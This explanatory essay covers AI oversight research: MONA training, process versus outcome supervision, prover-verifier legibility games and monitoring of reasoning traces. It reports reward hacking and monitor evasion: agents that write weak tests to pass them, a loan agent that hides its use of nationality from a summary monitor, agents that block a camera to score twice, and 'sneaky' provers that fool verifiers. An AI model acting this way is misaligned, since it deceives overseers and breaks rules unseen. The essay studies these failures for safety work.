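Suppose an AI agent has to write tests for a program and then write the program. Its total reward is an overseer's score for the tests plus the fraction of the tests that the program passes. Thorough tests might score 0.9 and lead to a program that passes 60% of them, for a total of 1.5. Weak tests might score 0.8 and lead to a program that passes them all, for a total of 1.8. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts the later reward when it adjusts the earlier step, so it teaches the agent to write weak tests, even though the overseer preferred the thorough ones.

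Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut this connection between steps. The title stands for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. Training adjusts each step to maximise only

immediate reward + overseer's approval,

where the approval is the overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. Later results don't count. In the example, training compares 0.9 with 0.8 and favours thorough tests. The optimisation is short-sighted, so any foresight has to come from the overseer. In an experiment of this kind, the agent trained with MONA earned less reward than one trained the ordinary way, but its programs did better on tests that the researchers had held back.

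Scoring each step does not by itself keep results from influencing how the reasoning is trained. In most of the mathematics experiments with step rewards, a right answer still reinforced the steps before it. Farquhar and colleagues gave both of their agents the same scores for each step and varied only whether later rewards also counted toward earlier steps.

In their loan experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. Another model read the summary and deducted reward for any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

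With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality. With MONA, it scored about as well as the cash flow allowed. The monitor's average penalty for each agent stayed below 0.002 on a scale that went up to 1. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, which showed that its decisions had depended on nationality, while the MONA agent's performance hardly changed. Anyone relying on the summaries would have thought both agents were following the rules, and choosing by results would have favored the ordinary agent, which was breaking them.

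This is good evidence that MONA can remove an incentive to break rules over several steps, at least in a small artificial task. But MONA still rewards a single step for looking better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues accept, for example, that it can't prevent sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear. A detailed, scholarly but mistaken argument for a step would earn approval in the same way, so MONA does not solve the problem of expert-looking reasoning.

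### The overseer's foresight sets the limit

An overseer who approves a step before seeing its result is predicting how well it will work. An agent that learns only from this approval can't learn that a step works well unless the overseer expects it to.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent behaves optimally if the approval for each step equals the step's value when followed by the best possible actions. They also prove that if the approval equals the step's value when a particular expert takes over afterwards, the agent does at least as well as that expert. An agent could therefore outperform its overseer, because it can find steps that the overseer would value but wouldn't have thought of.

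Both proofs assume that the overseer values the steps correctly. Suppose an expert would normally choose a plan that succeeds half the time. A second plan would succeed 80% of the time, but it looks strange, so the expert puts its chances at 30%. A third would succeed 20% of the time, but it is argued so well that the expert puts its chances at 70%. Training on this expert's approval teaches the agent to choose the third plan, so the agent does worse than the expert would have done alone.

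Human experts made errors like these in much of the research on judgment, including Tetlock's study of political forecasters. A developer who adopts approval-based oversight because results are hard to trust relies on good judgment, which people often lack.

David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, is more optimistic. In an interview with Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, he said he finds it much easier to evaluate research proposals than to come up with them, and often recognises a great idea he would not have had. He therefore expects that feedback from people like him could train an agent to do research much better than he can. The reviewers in the ideation study also thought they recognised promising ideas and were often wrong, but they were judging whole projects from a written plan. An overseer who approves one small step at a time has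 an easier task, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

The standard example of what approval might miss is "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go, replied that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He thought some of the openings that Go programs discovered were better examples, because they look bad until someone plays out about ten more moves. If he is right, an overseer with more time to look ahead could approve many moves that a hurried one would reject. To test the limit directly, he suggested training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur and measuring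 how far it surpasses that amateur.

### Byrnes's objection and the reply

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, examines an earlier version of this idea, in which an AI system thinks privately, proposes a step, and sometimes has a person audit the proposal before anything happens. He agrees that this avoids rewarding a system for gaining influence or resources in ways nobody noticed, but doubts that a system trained this way could accomplish much.

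One of his examples is an AI system that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. The question may be excellent, but the auditor can't tell without knowing most of what the system has learned about the design. Checking that the question is reasonable isn't enough either. The system gets no reward for a good aeroplane, so the auditor has to rate the useful question above perhaps a million others that sound just as sensible. An audit that thorough could amount to redoing the project.

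Decisions to gather information are even harder to judge. Suppose the system says it is unsure about a laser safety rule and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The purchase is worthwhile only if the system is in fact unsure. The auditor can judge whether a person would be unsure, but the system may know more or less than that person. Training would then favour requests that seem sensible to the auditor over those that fill gaps in the system's knowledge.

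Byrnes thinks that overseeing reasoning instead of results could limit a system so much that it couldn't do anything significant. He adds that this view depends on his expectations about how future AI will work and may not apply to language models, and that current systems might lose no capability or even gain some. His objection is strongest for long projects where context builds up over thousands of steps. It matters less for a forecast or a loan decision, where the overseer can read all the evidence.

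Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than ordinary training. They intend it for much more capable systems whose results people can't trust, and do not recommend it for today's systems. They also argue that developers can improve the overseer. Approval during training can be slow, so an overseer could commission a research project or open a prediction market before approving a step. The table lists the options they describe, from safest to least safe.

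| How the overseer decides on approval | What limits or weakens it |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help if the overseer finished the task | The agent learns only steps that the overseer could make use of |
| Predicts whether the step would help if the agent finished the task | The overseer has to see why the step is useful |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward and miss that the overseer would object to how the agent gets it |
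| Finishes the task itself and uses the result | The agent can steer the overseer towards a result the overseer would not want |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Most of the safety benefit disappears |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They tested the fourth option in the loan task. A fixed copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and its success counted as approval of the summary. The agent went back to using nationality.

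Evidence from forecasting suggests that the most reliable way to improve a judge of reasoning is to fit its scores to known results. But the more an overseer's approval depends on the results of the agent's own actions, the more it restores the incentive that MONA removes. Fitting the overseer once, to results that other people or earlier systems produced, seems a reasonable compromise. Constantly refitting it to the results of the agent in training would come close to rewarding the agent for those results.

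*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) shows, in a small experiment, how much can depend on the overseer. It used a toy world in which an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. An agent that blocks the camera can score twice. In the original published data, an agent with ordinary training did this 91.5% of the time, while one with a perfect overseer never did and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple models that had learned from examples to predict good and bad behaviour. The best resulting agent never cheated either, but it completed the task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for just 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original, and mostly failed at everything, so it had little opportunity to cheat. The result therefore doesn't show whether a learned overseer would be safe with a competent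 agent.

### What checkable reasoning costs

People may want reasoning they can check even when it doesn't improve the answer. A hospital or a court might reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate system if its staff can catch more of the errors.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured this trade-off at OpenAI. When they trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded only right answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was right.

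The researchers then trained the model as a *prover* alongside a much smaller *verifier*, which predicts whether a solution is correct. In a "helpful" role, the prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct, and in a "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated the same way. After each round, they retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution. This made it better at spotting subtle mistakes, so the helpful prover had to write solutions that were easy to tell apart from wrong ones.

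By the end of training, people could check the helpful solutions about as well as those from the model before training, and more of the solutions were correct. But the model was still less accurate than the one trained only on correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts this loss at 20 percentage points, from about 80% accuracy to 60%.

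Training relied on an answer key to decide which solutions were right, so the prover never learned from the verifier's output alone. When the researchers separately trained models to attack a verifier that had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, the attacks kept succeeding until about the fourth round. A developer couldn't train a verifier this way on questions without an answer key.

Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss in accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They first trained a solver for accuracy, then trained a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them, without changing the answers. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. They suggest that the older method may have done badly partly because the model had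 no space to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

A translator may be able to make a solver's answers checkable while keeping nearly all of the solver's accuracy. But it explains an answer the solver has already found, and its explanation need not match how the solver found it. This isn't a problem in mathematics, where a valid proof establishes the answer whoever wrote it, but in a loan decision, a persuasive explanation written afterwards could hide the real reason. The translator also has to keep the solver's answers when they are wrong, so its explanations are useful only to readers who can recognise a bad argument.

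The downside of rewarding checkable reasoning also depends on how a developer defines "checkable". *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores traces as more legible if they are short, don't repeat themselves and rarely change direction, and also tests whether a weaker model can continue from a partial trace. But changing direction can be useful. One model caught a sign error by going back over a geometry problem. Rewarding smooth, direct reasoning might discourage this kind of correction.

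### Leaving the trace unrewarded

A reasoning trace can also help an overseer notice that a system is about to break a rule or has misunderstood its task. Rewarding how traces read can make them less revealing, much as a manager learns less from a report written for an appraisal than from an employee's private notes. This is one reason to leave traces unrewarded, so that the overseer can use them as evidence.

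Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend that developers of current systems increase monitoring before resorting to MONA. They also advise against including a monitor's score in ordinary long-horizon training unless the developer can tolerate reasoning that the monitor fails to understand. This is the researchers' advice, not company policy. DeepSeek and Moonshot also left traces largely unrewarded in training R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5, though DeepSeek's stated reasons were practical.

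Traces can be uninformative even when training leaves them alone. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. The agent still didn't mention nationality, even though its decisions still depended on it. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. Rewarding only answers made the output of Kirchner's model hard to read and, in Yu's puzzle experiments, often reduced the trace's effect on the answer.

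Developers could get some of both benefits by leaving the trace unrewarded, using it for monitoring, and training the system to write a separate explanation that readers can check. Kirchner and colleagues also suggest separating the chain of thought from the proof. The explanation should then have no direct influence on the trace, but training one model to write both could still change how it reasons. That is a reason to have a separate translator write the explanation.

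### Combining reasoning and results

Ought argued for supervising process but expected most systems to fall somewhere between process and outcome supervision. It described a business adviser that learns from decisions people judge sensible before the results are known, and uses predicted long-term results only to choose among options that look equally good. It also described a search engine that scores each result on questions people understand, such as whether the author is an expert, and uses readers' ratings to decide how much each question counts. In the human forecasting tournament, too, scoring people on both process and accuracy lowered accuracy much less than scoring them on process alone.

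The simplest way to combine the two is a gate, which rewards the system for results but withholds the reward if a judge finds a fatal error such as an invented source. Chai's forecasting rubric had a similar gate, though it rewarded reasoning instead of results. A gate uses judges to catch bad work, which seems to be what they do most reliably, since marks for explanations separated bad forecasts from average ones much better than average ones from good ones.

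Gates can become less useful as a system improves. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 attempts contain an invented fact, and the judge catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It then penalises 80 attempts correctly and 45 wrongly. If training reduces the number of such attempts to 10 in 1,000, the same judge penalises 8 correctly and about 50 wrongly. Most penalties now fall on attempts without invented facts, and further training may teach the system to avoid whatever sets off the false alarms. The developer needs to recheck the gate during training and perhaps require a second opinion before applying a penalty.

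When some results are available, a developer can also use them to set the weights in a rubric, as Karvetski and colleagues did with their markers, and then use the rubric to score work whose results are months away. But those weights are based on the reasoners who produced the data, and they may be wrong for the reasoning a system produces after it has trained on the rubric.

A developer can check for this by keeping some questions out of training, waiting for their answers, and comparing the model's accuracy on them with its marks for reasoning. If the marks correlate with accuracy at 0.23, like the composite in the tournament, about 150 questions give an 80% chance of detecting the relationship. If the correlation is 0.07, like the human ratings, it takes about 1,600. A relationship too weak to find in several hundred questions is probably too weak to train on. A far smaller sample would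 have revealed the failure of the process reward model whose scores reached their maximum while accuracy dropped to zero. The questions should come from after training, because the correlation may have changed, and their results shouldn't feed back into the reward, or they will stop being an independent check.

Catching rare misconduct requires a different kind of audit. If a system breaks a rule in 1% of its tasks, an auditor who fully investigates 300 random tasks has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, assuming the auditor would recognise it. In the loan experiment, reading the summaries would not have revealed the violation. The researchers found it by changing the applicant's nationality and seeing that the decisions changed.

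### A proof, a three-month forecast and a thirty-year policy question

When a computer can check a proof, the developer can reward the proof and ignore how expert the reasoning looks. The computer checks every step, so a valid proof can't come from a lucky guess. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem would also pass. If they also want to understand the proof, a translator can write a readable version afterwards, and an error in that version wouldn't affect the theorem.

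A forecast of whether a government will fall within three months has no such check on its steps, but its result arrives soon enough to use. The developer can train the system on thousands of similar questions that have already resolved, then measure its Brier scores and calibration on new ones. The usual worry about rewarding results, that the system will manipulate them, is weaker here because a system that only writes a probability has little power over whether the government falls. The worry would be stronger if the system could also publish articles or trade on the outcome. Marks for reasoning can catch invented facts and give an early warning while results are pending, and the developer can validate those marks by checking whether they predict accuracy. The developer still needs hundreds of results, because one good forecast is weak evidence of the system's accuracy.

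Suppose a coastal city asks an AI system whether to build a sea barrier that should still protect it in 2056. The result will come too late to reward the system for being right. Rewarding a convenient substitute, such as how residents feel about the plan next year, would encourage the system to make the plan popular. Almost the only option left is to reward advice that experts approve in advance, but their approval depends on long-range foresight, where experts have the weakest record.

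The city can still check parts of the answer. Engineers can verify the calculations and sources, and compare the estimated cost with the actual cost of similar barriers. The system can forecast tide levels, construction prices and the city's population over the next one, three and five years, and the city can score those forecasts as they come due. Researchers can also test the method on decisions from the 1990s, using only documents from that time, although the model's training data may include how those decisions turned out. Good results on all these tests would be a reason to trust the system's facts and shorter forecasts. They would support its forecast for 2056 only if skill over five years carries over to thirty, which the city can't test before it has to decide. Even with a perfect forecast, the city would have to decide whether to spend money now to protect people who aren't born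 yet, which is partly a question of values.
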